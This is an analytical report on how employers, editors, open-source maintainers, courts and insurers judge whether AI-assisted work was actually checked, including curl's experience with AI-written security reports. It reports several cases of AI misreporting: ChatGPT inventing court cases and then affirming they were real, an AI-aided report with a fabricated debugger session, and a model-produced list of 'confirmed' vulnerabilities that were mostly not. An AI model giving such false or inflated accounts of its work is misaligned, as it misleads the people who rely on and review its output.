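Galdin and Silbert then built a mathematical model of the market as it was before ChatGPT and simulated what would happen if proposals revealed nothing about a worker's ability. In the simulation, employers hired workers in the top fifth by ability 19% less often and workers in the bottom fifth 14% more often. More able workers tend to charge more, so when they can't show their ability, they lose jobs to cheaper rivals. Average wages fell by 5%. Employers as a group lost nothing, because lower prices made up for weaker work.

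The actual change by 2024 was probably smaller, because employers still placed some value on proposals. The result also depends on how the model defines ability. Galdin and Silbert inferred ability mainly from workers' bids and the time they spent on proposals, assuming that more able workers find a good proposal easier to write. Nobody tested the workers' coding. Winning bids fell by about 5%, from $113 to $108, but bids in general fell by almost as much, and AI may simply have made coding jobs easier.

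### Callbacks, offers and interviews

Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the same website with a simpler measure of tailoring, the overlap in keywords between a cover letter and the job post. Their data cover five million letters sent over eight months for jobs in web programming and internet marketing. After the writing tool arrived, the correlation between tailoring and a callback (a private message from the employer) fell by 51%, and the correlation with a job offer fell by 79%. This supports Galdin and Silbert's main finding, although even the earlier letters were written after ChatGPT's release.

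Cui and colleagues found no change in the overall rate of hiring. This doesn't contradict the 19% and 14% in Galdin and Silbert's simulation, because those figures are about who gets the jobs, which can change even if the number of jobs filled doesn't. The overall hiring rate in the simulation fell by only 1.5%.

The evidence is less clear on whether a better letter helps the applicant. Cui and colleagues estimate that using the tool raised the chance of a callback by 3.6 percentage points, from a base of 7%. The estimate is statistically weak, and the effect faded after two months, perhaps because employers had begun to discount tailored letters. *Labor market signals* (2026), a paper from Tilburg University, reports two field experiments in which language models improved cover letters but did not increase interview invitations. The improvements were mostly in standard passages that had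 little influence on recruiters.

These results would both make sense if recruiters reward attention to the job rather than polish. The Freelancer.com tool used the job description to write about the job itself, which employers had valued, and it gave applicants a brief advantage. In the Tilburg experiments, models mainly improved the parts of a letter that could go to any employer, and applicants gained no advantage.

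Workers could also edit the tool's letters, but most sent them with little or no change. When a worker spent longer than usual editing, an offer was more likely. Each additional standard deviation of editing time was associated with an increase of about half the average offer rate. Workers may have corrected mistakes or added something only they knew. But they may also have spent more time on the jobs that suited them best, where they would have received more offers anyway.

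### Reputation, affiliation and trial work

As proposals became less informative, employers on Freelancer.com gave more weight to reputation, which the website calculates mostly from reviews and past jobs. Galdin and Silbert estimate that the value employers placed on a standard deviation in reputation rose by 65%, while Cui and colleagues found only a 5% rise in the correlation between reputation and callbacks. The two measures aren't directly comparable, and employers had more time to adjust in Galdin and Silbert's study, whose later period begins about a year after the tool's launch.

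A worker's reputation is harder to fake than a proposal and just as quick to read, but it reflects earlier jobs. In Galdin and Silbert's model, the characteristics employers could see, including reputation, accounted for only about 3% of the differences in ability, so employers who rely on them learn little about who will do a particular job well.

Newcomers stand to lose the most, because they can't earn a rating until someone hires them. A well-tailored proposal used to be one of the few ways they could get noticed. Workers with no previous job on the website sent 13% of applications before ChatGPT and 21% afterwards, so more people now depend on employers being willing to try someone unknown.

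Kusumegi and colleagues predict that editors will rely more on authors' reputations and institutions when judging manuscripts. That would disadvantage researchers at little-known universities, but the study has no data on whether editors are doing this. Organization Science instead doubled its number of senior editors, which is fairer to unknown authors but is possible only while enough people volunteer.

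In Tuck's *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, an article from the business school where Galdin teaches, she suggests that employers could instead hold live interviews, set tests, or hire someone for the first 10% of a job before committing to the rest. Such a trial produces evidence about the work itself and is open to newcomers. On a typical $113 coding job, it would cost about $11 and take the time of someone who can judge the code. Many employers on the website may lack that skill, which is one reason they hire a freelancer.

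### People who write in a second language

Employers who judged applicants by their English turned away some people who could have done the job well. Cui and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Wiles and others, in which some workers on an online labour market received help with their applications, mostly corrections to spelling and grammar. Those workers were more successful at finding jobs, and their employers were just as satisfied as those who hired workers without this help. If the errors had been a reliable sign of poor work, employers who hired people with corrected applications should have been disappointed more often.

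This also complicates the finding that employers on Freelancer.com placed no value on clear English. Galdin and Silbert studied only coding jobs, where clients may forgive clumsy sentences. Their score gives clear English at most two of 28 points before rescaling. Bad spelling may still have mattered in other kinds of work.

Generative tools do more than check spelling. Cui and colleagues found that the weakest writers gained about twice as much in tailoring as the best ones. But the website offered its tool only to paying members, on plans from about $9 a month, and the researchers' simulations suggest that workers without access lose jobs to those who have it. A free chatbot reduces that disadvantage for anyone who thinks to use one.

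Whether evaluators make more mistakes as a result depends on how they used the writing. *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* (Cowgill, Hernandez-Lagos and Wright, 2026) shows mathematically that applicants' access to generative AI can increase or decrease an evaluator's errors. An employer who used to reject good programmers for their grammar will probably make fewer errors, while one who correctly read a tailored proposal as a sign of effort will make more. In a related experiment that Cui and colleagues attribute to the same team, employers and investors became less accurate overall, but they had been told whether applicants used AI, which employers seldom know.

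The evidence of a benefit in research is weaker than it looks from the headline figures. Kusumegi and colleagues found the largest increases in output among authors with Asian names at Asian institutions, and took this as a sign that models make it easier to write in a second language. But the artefact that Renault and colleagues identified grows with the share of papers that the detector flags. For the author with ten papers a year, flagging 20% of them would produce an apparent rise of 25%, and flagging 45% would produce a rise of 82%. The difference between the groups could therefore arise just because researchers in Asia use models more often. They may well do so because the models help, but how much the models help is unknown.

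After controlling for AI use and readability, Gartenberg and colleagues found that Organization Science was about 32 percentage points more likely to immediately reject papers from teams based entirely in countries where English isn't the main language. Using AI did not measurably narrow this gap, and readability had so little influence on these decisions that better prose could hardly have closed it. Gartenberg and colleagues suggest that topics, methods and theoretical framing may contribute. Editors' opinions of unfamiliar institutions may also contribute, and if editors come to rely more on affiliation, the authors who most needed help with their English could be worse off than before.

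## Security reports to curl and rules for code contributors

Editors and employers often never learn whether the work they judged was sound, but programmers can find out more easily by reading the code and running it. The best-documented case is curl, a free program and software library for transferring data over the internet, with an estimated 30 billion installations in phones, cars, servers and other devices. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, has published figures for years on how many of the security reports sent to the project turn out to be right.

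In a vulnerability report, someone claims that a program has a flaw that attackers could exploit, and explains what triggers it and what harm could follow, such as an attacker running their own code on someone else's computer. *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025) describes how curl handles these reports. They arrive through HackerOne, a website that handles them for many software projects. A team of seven experienced maintainers then reads the relevant code, runs any test the reporter supplied and asks questions, which can take hours or several days. If the report is right, the team fixes the flaw and publishes it under a CVE number, an identifier from an international list of known vulnerabilities.

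Three or four people spend perhaps half an hour each on every report, and sometimes up to three hours, according to Stenberg's *Death by a thousand slops* (2025). At half an hour each, a report takes about two hours of work. At that rate, the team spends roughly 13 hours on reports for every real vulnerability if 15% of reports are right, and 40 hours if 5% are. Some of Stenberg's colleagues have only three hours a week for curl.

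### Better-looking reports that took longer to reject

By January 2024 curl had received 415 reports through its bug bounty, which paid people for finding real vulnerabilities. The team had confirmed 64 as vulnerabilities, and 77 more described ordinary bugs or something similar. The remaining two thirds described no problem. Stenberg wrote in *The I in LLM stands for intelligence* (2024) that such reports had been easy to recognise and had rarely wasted much time, but that he was now worried about reports that looked better and were just as wrong.

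One of them had arrived on 28 December 2023. It was neatly laid out in proper English and proposed a fix, and its sender had a decent reputation score on HackerOne. It claimed that curl's code for WebSocket, a protocol for two-way connections, could write more data into a piece of memory than would fit. Stenberg read the code three times in 19 minutes without finding the flaw, then asked exactly where it was. He concluded that there was no flaw only after repeated questions and numerous invented answers, and closed the report that afternoon.

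In 2025 reports of this kind, which Stenberg calls "AI slop", became common. The share of reports that the team confirmed fell from above 15% in earlier years to below 5%. Recognisable slop can't explain the whole fall. In July 2025 Stenberg counted about 20% of the year's submissions as slop and about 5% as genuine vulnerabilities, so even without the slop, only about 6% would have been genuine. He suspected that AI had also misled many of the other reporters, who had hidden its traces better.

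### The HTTP/3 report of May 2025

On 4 May 2025, a user called evilginx sent curl a report titled *HTTP/3 Stream Dependency Cycle Exploit*. HTTP/3 is the newest version of the protocol that browsers use to fetch web pages, and can carry several streams of data at once. The user claimed that a malicious server could corrupt curl's memory by declaring that streams 3 and 7 depended on each other.

The security report had seven numbered sections, like a professional security audit. They contained code for the malicious server, a script to launch the attack, and instructions for GDB, a tool for pausing a running program and looking inside it. The instructions were to pause curl at a function called `ngtcp2_http3_handle_priority_frame`, and a passage headed "Expected Output" showed the program crashing there. Even the details were consistent. The server's code sent long runs of the letter A, and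 the report said that the numeric code for that letter would appear repeatedly in a part of the processor where it didn't belong, which is what a programmer would look for after this kind of attack.

Citing a talk by Stenberg, Brockmeier (2026) reports in *Open source security in spite of AI* that the function did not exist in curl and the debugger session was fake. A program can't crash inside a function it doesn't have, so nobody can have followed the instructions and seen that output. This is about as conclusive as evidence of unchecked work gets. In principle, a maintainer can find such a mistake quickly by searching the code for the function's name, much as one can look up a hallucinated reference. But this name begins with that of a separate library that curl can use for HTTP/3, so someone who didn't find the function in curl could still think it belonged to that library. Stenberg said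 that he was still inexperienced with such reports and wasted "far too much time" on this one.

The public copy does contain one visible slip. Nothing follows the words "Prepared by:", although someone may have removed a name before publication.

### Almost every report uses AI, and most are good

Stenberg gave that talk at FOSDEM, a conference for open-source developers, at the start of February 2026. He said he recognised AI reports because they were too polite, too long and in "all perfect English". Good English had become a warning sign, though never a fair one. He had recognised this two years earlier, when he wrote that reporters who struggle with English may reasonably use a model to express themselves.

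Within weeks, signs of AI no longer helped to sort the reports, because almost all of them had such signs. In *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), written in April, Stenberg reported that slop had stopped being a problem in March and that the team was again confirming 15% or 16% of reports. By October, he wrote, every one of the hundreds of recent reports had involved AI to some extent, and they were typically accurate.

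The return to 15% understates the improvement, because many reports that the team doesn't confirm as vulnerabilities still describe real bugs.

| Reports to curl | Confirmed vulnerabilities | Ordinary bugs | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounty reports up to January 2024 (415) | 15% | 19% | 66% |
| 2025 | below 5% | no figure | no figure |
| 2026 | 15–16% in April | about 43% | about 40% |
| Anthropic's scan, November 2026 (45) | 11% | 80% | 9% |

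The last row comes from OSS Scanner, which the AI company Anthropic uses to search important open-source software for flaws. On 5 November an automated email reported 45 vulnerabilities in curl. According to Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026), the maintainers agreed with five and judged 36 to be ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs, and following the advice in the remaining one would have created the vulnerability it described. Nine in ten findings therefore identified something worth fixing, but only one in nine (11%) was a vulnerability. The maintainers had recently become stricter about what counts as a minor vulnerability, so the 11% looks worse beside the earlier figures than it is.

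Maintainers also have to check findings that are labelled as confirmed. In May someone with access to Mythos, an Anthropic model known for finding security flaws, scanned curl and sent the team a report listing five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of checking, Stenberg and his colleagues concluded that only one was a vulnerability. Three of the others were behaviour that curl's documentation already described, and the fourth was an ordinary bug.

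These figures measure whether reports were right, and the project has no record of whether their senders checked them. Reporters in 2026 may check no more than those in 2025 did, but have tools that make fewer mistakes. In under three years, polished English went from being no particular warning to suggesting that a report was unverified, and then to appearing in nearly all reports, good and bad. Someone who learned to distrust it in 2025 and still did so the following spring would have rejected reports of real vulnerabilities.

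### Did ending the rewards help?

The bounty had paid between $500 and $10,000 per vulnerability, depending on severity. Stenberg ended it on 31 January 2026, partly to remove the incentive to report made-up vulnerabilities. The slop disappeared in March, but it is unclear how much ending the bounty contributed. curl also moved its reporting from HackerOne to GitHub, a site where programmers share code, at the end of January and back again on 1 March, and AI tools were improving throughout this period.

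The early signs conflicted. On 4 February Stenberg posted that ending the bounty might not make much difference, but later that month he wrote that the flow had "dried out substantially". After curl returned to HackerOne, still without rewards, it received more reports than ever.

Ending payments could have raised the share of good reports by driving away people who were guessing, but it could hardly have led anyone to find more flaws. The team confirmed 81 vulnerabilities between January and mid-November 2026, compared with 87 during the bounty's nearly seven years. Better tools must account for most of the increase. Developers of 27 other projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg in a social media poll that they were seeing the same trend. The poll was informal, but those projects didn't all end a bounty that winter.

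Money also doesn't fully explain the earlier increase in reports. According to HackerOne's figures, reports to curl rose sharply while other open-source projects with bounties, such as Ruby and Node, had no meaningful increase. Someone in the FOSDEM audience came from a project that had seen a 600% increase despite never paying for reports. Ending the bounty may have reduced the slop, but we can't tell from this evidence by how much.

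### Declarations, bans, shame and fees

Stenberg had first tried several other filters, including a question on the submission form asking whether the reporter had used AI. Three or four people said they had, and then the admissions stopped. Saying no was easy and impossible to disprove, while saying yes invited suspicion. Even an honest answer would have shown only whether AI was used, not whether anyone had checked the report. Unlike a box ticked by an anonymous account, a signed declaration in law or medicine puts a known person's career at risk.

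Bans failed for a similar reason. A banned reporter could open a new account the next day. arXiv's ban is a stronger deterrent because scientists publish under their own names and want credit for their papers. HackerOne's reputation scores, which fall when a project rejects a report, deterred established users a little and newcomers hardly at all. A good score didn't guarantee a good report either, as the WebSocket case showed.

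Stenberg said public shaming worked to some degree, but not well enough. The project publishes the reports it rejects, and he kept a public list of the worst. That can embarrass a security researcher who hopes to find work, but it has little effect on someone using a throwaway account. It also doesn't deter people who sincerely believe that a chatbot has found a flaw, because they don't expect to be embarrassed.

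Several people suggested an entry fee, which curl has never tried. A fee is closer to a costly signal than a declaration is, because only someone who has verified a flaw can expect the money back. But the amounts are hard to set. A reader of Brockmeier's article proposed charging $10 for each report and paying $20 for each real one. A reporter would then need at least an even chance of being right to avoid losing money on average, and even in curl's good years fewer than one report in six was a confirmed vulnerability. Under the old bounty, a reporter with only a 2% chance at the smallest reward would have found a refundable $10 fee worth paying. In *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026), Stenberg objected that international payments and refunds would create work and that a fee would shut out some people with genuine findings. The second objection is stronger now that most reports describe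 a real problem.

In July 2026, curl accepted no vulnerability reports for a month. The maintainers recovered and knew of no emergency that followed, although Stenberg wrote at the end of the month that it was too early to rule out harm. Like arXiv's cap on submissions, the pause protected people's time but did not separate checked work from unchecked work. It could also have delayed a serious report. On 15 September, six weeks after the pause ended, the team received a report of the most serious flaw in curl for three years.

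### Minor flaws in public

By October about ten reports were arriving each day, and sorting them took up most of Stenberg's week. Since 26 October curl has asked people to report flaws of low or medium severity openly on GitHub, and only the two highest grades stay private. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, says that more than 90% of submissions in recent years were below those two grades. He expected the change to spread the work over more people, not to reduce it. Anyone can now comment on whether a report is right, how serious it is and whether the proposed fix is complete. Attackers can also read the reports, and they have longer to exploit a flaw before users receive the fix, so curl still handles the more serious flaws privately.

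The project received more than 50 reports this way by mid-November. In the week to 21 November it received eight and confirmed none. But Stenberg wrote that it had become easy to turn a rejected security report into an ordinary bug report, because it was already in the right place. On 5 December he had 19 confirmed vulnerabilities waiting for the next release and had just received 25 more findings from Anthropic's scanner. The team postponed all 25 until after the release, so the project still has too few people to check reports, even though the reports have improved.

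Handling security reports in public also gives outsiders some evidence that a person looked at a report before accepting or rejecting it, because they can see the maintainers' questions and reasons.

### Evidence that a maintainer can run

The September report described how a malicious server could, under rare conditions, run its own code on a computer that was uploading a file with curl. Luna Tong of Anthropic, who had found the flaw with the company's scanner, made the claim easy to verify by including a Docker image, a package that contains a program and everything it needs to run. The maintainers could start it and watch the attack happen on their own machines, and they confirmed the flaw within hours.

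Programmers call such a demonstration a reproducer. The HTTP/3 report also seemed to have one, but its most persuasive part was a printed result. A model can invent a printed result as easily as the pasted test output that Willison recommends, but describing a crash won't make curl crash on a maintainer's computer.

A reproducer also used to show that the reporter had checked the claim, because building one was among the hardest parts of the job. According to Stenberg, it now takes "just a prompt or two", so a working reproducer is much weaker evidence that a human checked anything. It is still just as good evidence that the bug is real, which usually matters more to a maintainer deciding whether to fix something.

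A reproducer doesn't settle whether a bug matters. Stenberg complains that models combine curl's options in sequences that no real application would use, and report the result as a vulnerability. Each of the 45 findings in Anthropic's batch came with a reproducer, but 36 were bugs and not vulnerabilities. To judge severity, a person has to know how people use the software, which a reproducer doesn't show.

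The reports also take longer to read, because they now run to hundreds of lines and often repeat themselves. The curl project's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* asks people to explain the problem briefly "in your own human voice". A short summary saves the maintainers time, but it is weak evidence that the reporter understands the problem, because a model can write one on request.

### LLVM's rule about answering questions

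LLVM is a collection of tools for building compilers, the programs that turn source code into instructions a computer can carry out. Its maintainers faced the same problem with proposed code changes. They used to review almost anything a newcomer sent, because the effort of preparing a change suggested that the person was interested and might stay to help. Models have removed much of that effort, so sending a change is now weaker evidence of interest.

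The project spent months on a response. According to It's FOSS, an early draft by Reid Kleckner, an LLVM developer at Google, would have limited newcomers to 150 lines of code, not counting tests. Kleckner dropped the limit after discussions with other developers, and moved away from the vague idea that contributors should "own" their work. He presented the new version in *LLVM AI tool policy: human in the loop*, where he wrote that contributors should never have to say "I don't know, an LLM did it". He was still revising the text in January 2026, and it has since taken effect.

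LLVM's policy lets contributors use any tool, but they must read and review everything a model generates before asking anyone else to review it. They must also label contributions with substantial AI content and be able to answer questions about their work. A maintainer who thinks a change breaks these rules uses a standard reply to ask the contributor why it deserves a review. If the contributor doesn't improve the change, moderators can lock the discussion. The policy calls a contribution "extractive" if reviewing it takes more effort than the change is worth to the project.

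A reviewer's questions can show whether a contributor checked the work even when the finished text doesn't, because the contributor can't prepare every answer in advance. Suppose someone proposes that the compiler replace division by eight with a faster operation, which shifts a number's binary digits three places to the right. Both methods give 2 for 16, but a reviewer asks about negative numbers. In C, −1 divided by 8 is 0, because C drops the fraction, but the shift gives −1. Someone who tested the change properly has already met this problem and can say in a sentence how the code avoids it, while someone who only copied the code has to start working it out. Answering is therefore much easier after checking, as a costly signal requires, and the question concerns the substance of the change.

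However, a contributor can paste a reviewer's question into a chatbot. One participant in the LLVM discussion immediately raised this problem, and added that a forwarded answer is no better than "an LLM did it" and wastes far more of the reviewer's time. Stenberg had described the same experience at FOSDEM, saying that maintainers were talking to "a proxy for a bot". The policy discourages the practice but provides no way to detect it.

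In the example of 600 checked and 400 unchecked pieces of work, suppose 90% of the contributors who checked their work can answer a reviewer's question well, and 20% of those who did not can. A good answer then lowers the chance that the work is unchecked from 40% to 13%. If the contributors who did not check start forwarding the question to a model, and 85% of them return a good answer, the chance falls only to 39%, so the reviewer has spent time on the question and learned almost nothing about whether the contributor checked the work.

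In 2023, forwarding questions to a model still exposed bad reports, because the model's answers about WebSocket didn't match the code. A current model would probably answer the question about negative numbers correctly. The exchange can still improve the submitted code, since a reviewer can test the answer and a correct one is useful whoever wrote it. But it no longer shows that a human understood the code before submitting it.

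A live conversation would make forwarding harder, much as live interviews would for job applicants. But volunteers in different time zones can't hold one for every change, and it would be hard on people who read English well but speak it poorly. Understanding is also only a proxy for checking, because a contributor may understand a change perfectly without ever having run it.

The policy's example of strong evidence is a change that came with a proof from Alive2, a tool that checks whether a compiler's rewritten code still behaves as the original allows. For the division example, Alive2 would report −1 as an input on which the two versions differ. A reviewer can rerun the proof without relying on the contributor's understanding. But Alive2 can handle only some kinds of change, and it can't show whether a change is worth having.

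### Do such rules work?

Rules like LLVM's have become common. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (2026) examined 281 AI policies in popular open-source projects and found that 67% demand a high level of human involvement, such as reviewing the code, testing it or answering questions. Only 43% state that contributors are responsible for what they submit. *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (2026) found that 51% of the policies it analysed require people to disclose AI use, often only when the use is "significant" or "meaningful", which leaves contributors to decide which uses qualify.

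These are counts of what projects ask for. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of contributions before and after such a rule, so it is unknown whether the rule leads people to check more. LLVM could start by counting how often its maintainers use their label for extractive contributions, but that would miss the unchecked changes they accepted. A better measure would be how often the project later has to undo or repair changes from new contributors.

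curl's experience suggests that asking is not enough. In January 2026 Stenberg wasn't worried about AI-written code changes, because about 200 automated jobs test each one before a person needs to look at it. By October such changes had increased steeply, and many contributors were answering the maintainers with long AI-generated explanations. He suspected that some of them didn't understand the code they had submitted, since code can pass the tests even if its contributor doesn't understand it. curl responded by limiting each contributor to two open proposals at a time, whether or not they use AI.

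Many of the newcomers have turned out to be useful. By late November 2026, curl had merged code from more than 200 people that year, more than in any previous year, and had accepted at least ten changes from each of five new contributors. Stenberg thinks AI gave many of the newcomers the help and confidence they needed. He now spends more of his time reviewing their work.

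## Signatures and declarations that a human has reviewed the work

An attestation is a signed or ticked statement that a named person has reviewed a piece of work. In two well-documented cases, neither involving a language model, the signatures of employees under oath and of doctors approving decisions were not much better evidence of checking than the answers anonymous reporters gave to curl's question about AI use. They should have been, because the employees and doctors were risking their careers and the reporters were not.

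### 400 affidavits a day

In nearly half of American states, a lender usually needs a court judgment to take back a house. The lender can avoid a trial by filing an affidavit, a written statement in which an employee with personal knowledge of the loan swears to what the homeowner owes. If the homeowner doesn't contest the case, that affidavit is the only evidence the judge sees.

Jeffrey Stephan signed these affidavits for GMAC Mortgage. In June 2010 Thomas Cox, a retired bank lawyer volunteering to help homeowners in Maine, questioned him under oath. According to the transcript, which Mother Jones published, Stephan signed 6,000 to 8,000 documents a month and received about 400 a day. A team of 14 filled in his name and brought him the papers in folders, but did not check that the contents were accurate. Stephan compared the papers with GMAC's computer system, but he didn't know how the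 company made sure the system was right.

Signing 400 documents in an eight-hour day would leave Stephan at most 72 seconds for each. That is enough time to compare a few figures with a screen, but by signing the affidavits he attested to much more. Cox listed the claims in his written testimony to Congress, *Foreclosed Justice* (2010): that the signer had custody of the loan records, knew the facts personally, had attached true copies of the mortgage documents, and had sworn to all this in front of a notary. Stephan had no custody of the records, didn't look at the attachments, and hadn't appeared before the notary.

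A judge could not see any of this in the affidavit. A lawyer had drafted it, and Cox said it looked straightforward "to an unsuspecting eye". The notary's certificate, which should have confirmed the oath, was also false.

The mortgage companies called these "technical defects" and insisted that the underlying facts were true. This is a serious defence, because an unchecked document can be correct. Cox replied that many of the facts were wrong. In one Maine case, an officer of JPMorgan Chase swore that the bank had transferred a loan to a trust in 2009, although the trust had stopped accepting loans in 2005. Cox estimated that when his network of lawyers opposed the companies' requests for judgment without trial, judges denied more than 75% of them. A judge can deny such a request over missing paperwork, so this figure doesn't measure how many debts were wrong, and Cox was an advocate for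 the homeowners. He also estimated that fewer than 6% of the Maine homeowners who needed legal help could get it, so in most cases nobody tested the affidavit.

Cox exposed the practice by asking the signer, Stephan, what he had done. A Florida court had already penalised GMAC in 2006 over a similar affidavit, and the company had ignored its own lawyer's instruction to fix the problem. After Stephan's testimony, GMAC's parent company halted evictions in 23 states, according to the ABA Journal's *Ally Employee's Admission Could Pave Way to Nationwide Foreclosure Challenges*.

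"Robo-signing" happened at more than one company. A Chase employee had no personal knowledge of the documents she signed, but said in a deposition that she had "personal knowledge that my staff has personal knowledge", according to ProPublica's summary. A Florida lawyer collected 150 depositions from bank workers. Some could not define "affidavit", and several admitted they had known they were lying, the Honolulu Star-Advertiser reported in *'Robo-signers' were no experts*.

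### 1.2 seconds per claim

In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that a system called PXDX let doctors at Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers, reject claims on medical grounds without opening the patient's file. Over two months in 2022, the doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One medical director, Cheryl Dopke, had denied about 60,000 claims in one month.

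At that speed, all 300,000 denials took about 100 hours of doctors' time. Some of the reviews could have been careful, but not many. Even if the doctors had spent no time on 99% of the claims, they would have had only two minutes for each of the rest.

One patient suspected that Dopke had taken little care with his case but had no way to find out how long she had spent on it. The reporters learned the time from internal records and former Cigna officials.

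Cigna replied that it uses the technology to verify the coding on standard, low-cost procedures and to pay doctors faster, according to The Hospitalist. It has also said that these reviews don't deny anyone care because they take place after treatment, though they can leave a patient with the bill. If PXDX only compares a diagnosis code with a list, a computer can do that in far less than a second, so the speed is unremarkable, but it is hard to see what the doctor's signature adds. Cigna members who sued the company in California argue that state rules require a "thorough, fair, and objective" review. A patient who learns that a medical director rejected a claim on medical grounds will naturally assume that a doctor considered it.

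The review time also doesn't show how many of the denials were wrong. In May 2023 Cathy McMorris Rodgers, the chair of a congressional committee, cited figures from Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans, which are private plans for people on the government's Medicare programme. ProPublica reported that members appealed about one in five refusals to authorise treatment and that about 80% of those appeals succeeded, so Cigna eventually reversed about 16% of the refusals. But these were decisions made before treatment, under different plans, and people are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case.

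### Time per decision as evidence

A very short review time is strong evidence that nobody reviewed the work carefully, because it limits how much anyone could have read. A long review time is much weaker evidence of a careful review, because a file can be open while nobody is reading it. Atlassian's participants also spent longer on the polished proposal but raised fewer of its flaws. If an insurer required its doctors to spend at least a minute on each claim, its records would soon show at least a minute for each one, whether or not the doctors had read it.

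Dividing a person's total output by their working hours gives a cruder measure, but it is harder to manipulate because an employer has to pay for the hours. For Dopke, 60,000 denials in a month would mean one about every ten seconds, even if she did nothing else full-time. The calculation doesn't require a software log, but it does require the number of documents one person signed, which outsiders rarely know. Cox got that number by questioning Stephan under oath, and the reporters got it from company records. A court or regulator could ask for it.

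A quick signature can still be honest if someone else did the checking and the document says so. The Chase employee's answer would have been a reasonable description of how a large bank works if her staff had checked the files and she had sworn only that they had.

### What a lawyer's signature already certifies

Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which govern civil cases in American federal courts, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that its legal arguments are "warranted by existing law", as far as the lawyer knows after a reasonable inquiry. A lawyer who cites a case without checking whether it exists has not made a reasonable inquiry, so invented citations broke the rules before any court wrote a rule about AI.

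The best-known judgment on signing unchecked work is Judge P. Kevin Castel's June 2023 decision in *Mata v. Avianca*. Roberto Mata had sued the airline over an injury on a flight. His lawyer, Steven Schwartz, used ChatGPT to find supporting cases, and it invented several. Schwartz could not practise in that court, so a colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the filing without looking up any of the cases. LoDuca told the judge that he had read the document for flow and large grammatical errors, but text from a language model is usually fluent and grammatical anyway.

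The airline's lawyers said they couldn't find most of the cases, and Castel ordered LoDuca to file copies. LoDuca filed what appeared to be extracts from the decisions, but ChatGPT had made those up too. Castel called the legal analysis in one of them gibberish, and the clerk of the appeals court it was attributed to confirmed that no such case existed. Schwartz had also asked the chatbot whether the cases were real, and it answered that they were, as Illinois Courts recounts.

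Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. He saw nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool, and wrote that things would have looked quite different if the lawyers had admitted the problem when the airline raised it. But he found that LoDuca had acted in bad faith by signing without reading any of the cases. LoDuca hadn't used ChatGPT and said he hadn't known that Schwartz had, but his signature still made him responsible.

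More names on a document don't necessarily mean more checking. In December 2025 Judge Julie Robinson asked the lawyers for Lexos Media, a patent owner, to explain nonexistent quotations and citations in a brief, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge Slams Patent Lawyers for AI-Hallucinated Cites in Brief* (2025). FindLaw describes five lawyers who each left the checking to someone else. In February 2026 Robinson imposed fines, ordered one of them to report himself to his state bar and refused to let them file a corrected brief. Reason's *AI-Generated Briefing Must Be Cite-Checked by Lawyer, Not Just a Paralegal* (2026) covers a decision that the lawyer must check the citations personally and can't just delegate the work to a junior.

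### 2,334 known cases

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a database of court decisions about invented citations and other hallucinated content. At the end of 2025 it contained 712 cases, about 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 23 November 2026 it contained 2,334, according to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026).

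New cases have become less frequent during 2026. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in roughly the first eight weeks of the fourth. He mainly credits better models and tools. The fall is probably real but smaller than it looks, because he will presumably find more decisions from recent months. He must have found about 230 older decisions after the end of 2025, since the 1,390 cases from 2026 and the 712 add up to 2,102, about 230 short of his total.

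The database also can't show how many lawyers fail to check, because it includes only invented material that someone noticed and a judge wrote about. Many of the cases involve people who represent themselves. Vaquill's *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* (2026), a vendor's page based on the same database, counts 207 American decisions involving a lawyer in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to 10 October. Charlotin told Robert that he doesn't think there are that many cases, "all things considered". American federal courts alone had 633,000 civil cases pending in 2025, according to official statistics cited in Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*

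Penalties for lawyers range from a training course to indefinite suspension. A federal judge in Maine ordered a lawyer to take a course on generative AI and set up checking procedures at her firm, according to Bloomberg Law's *Lawyer Who Misused AI Issued Non-Monetary Sanctions by Judge* (2026). In Mississippi, both sides of a dispute over legal fees cited invented cases, and the judge removed all four lawyers, as Steptoe reports. An Alabama lawyer had to pay more than $55,000 towards the other side's legal fees, and the court recommended that the state bar find the lawyer incompetent to practise, according to UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist*. In November 2026, Ohio's highest court indefinitely suspended a Cleveland lawyer for dishonesty about four invented cases and for other violations, according to Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other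 Ethics Violations* (2026).

Courts seem to care a great deal about how lawyers respond once an error is found. The New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage* describes a New York appeal in which a lawyer cited 23 fake cases, many of them after a warning, and argued that 90% of the citations were accurate, which did not impress the court. In Delaware, a local lawyer who had received a filing at the last minute took responsibility for its errors and escaped a fine, while two colleagues were fined, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. Such leniency encourages people to admit mistakes, but it also makes the size of a penalty a poor guide to how little checking took place.

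### Certificates compared with links and copies

Many courts have responded by asking for another signature. In December 2025 a tracker kept by the law firm Ropes & Gray listed 190 American court orders and rules that required disclosure of AI use, verification of its output, or both. Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings* reports that in June 2026 the state's judges told filers to independently verify all citations and evidence produced by generative AI, and threatened to end the cases of those who don't. Florida's new rule requires filings to include a verification that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited" (quoted in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations*, 2026). From the start of 2027, the federal appeals court in Denver will require lawyers and people representing themselves to certify that a human has verified every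 cited authority and quotation. The court can dismiss an appeal over a violation, according to Henderson's *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule* (2026).

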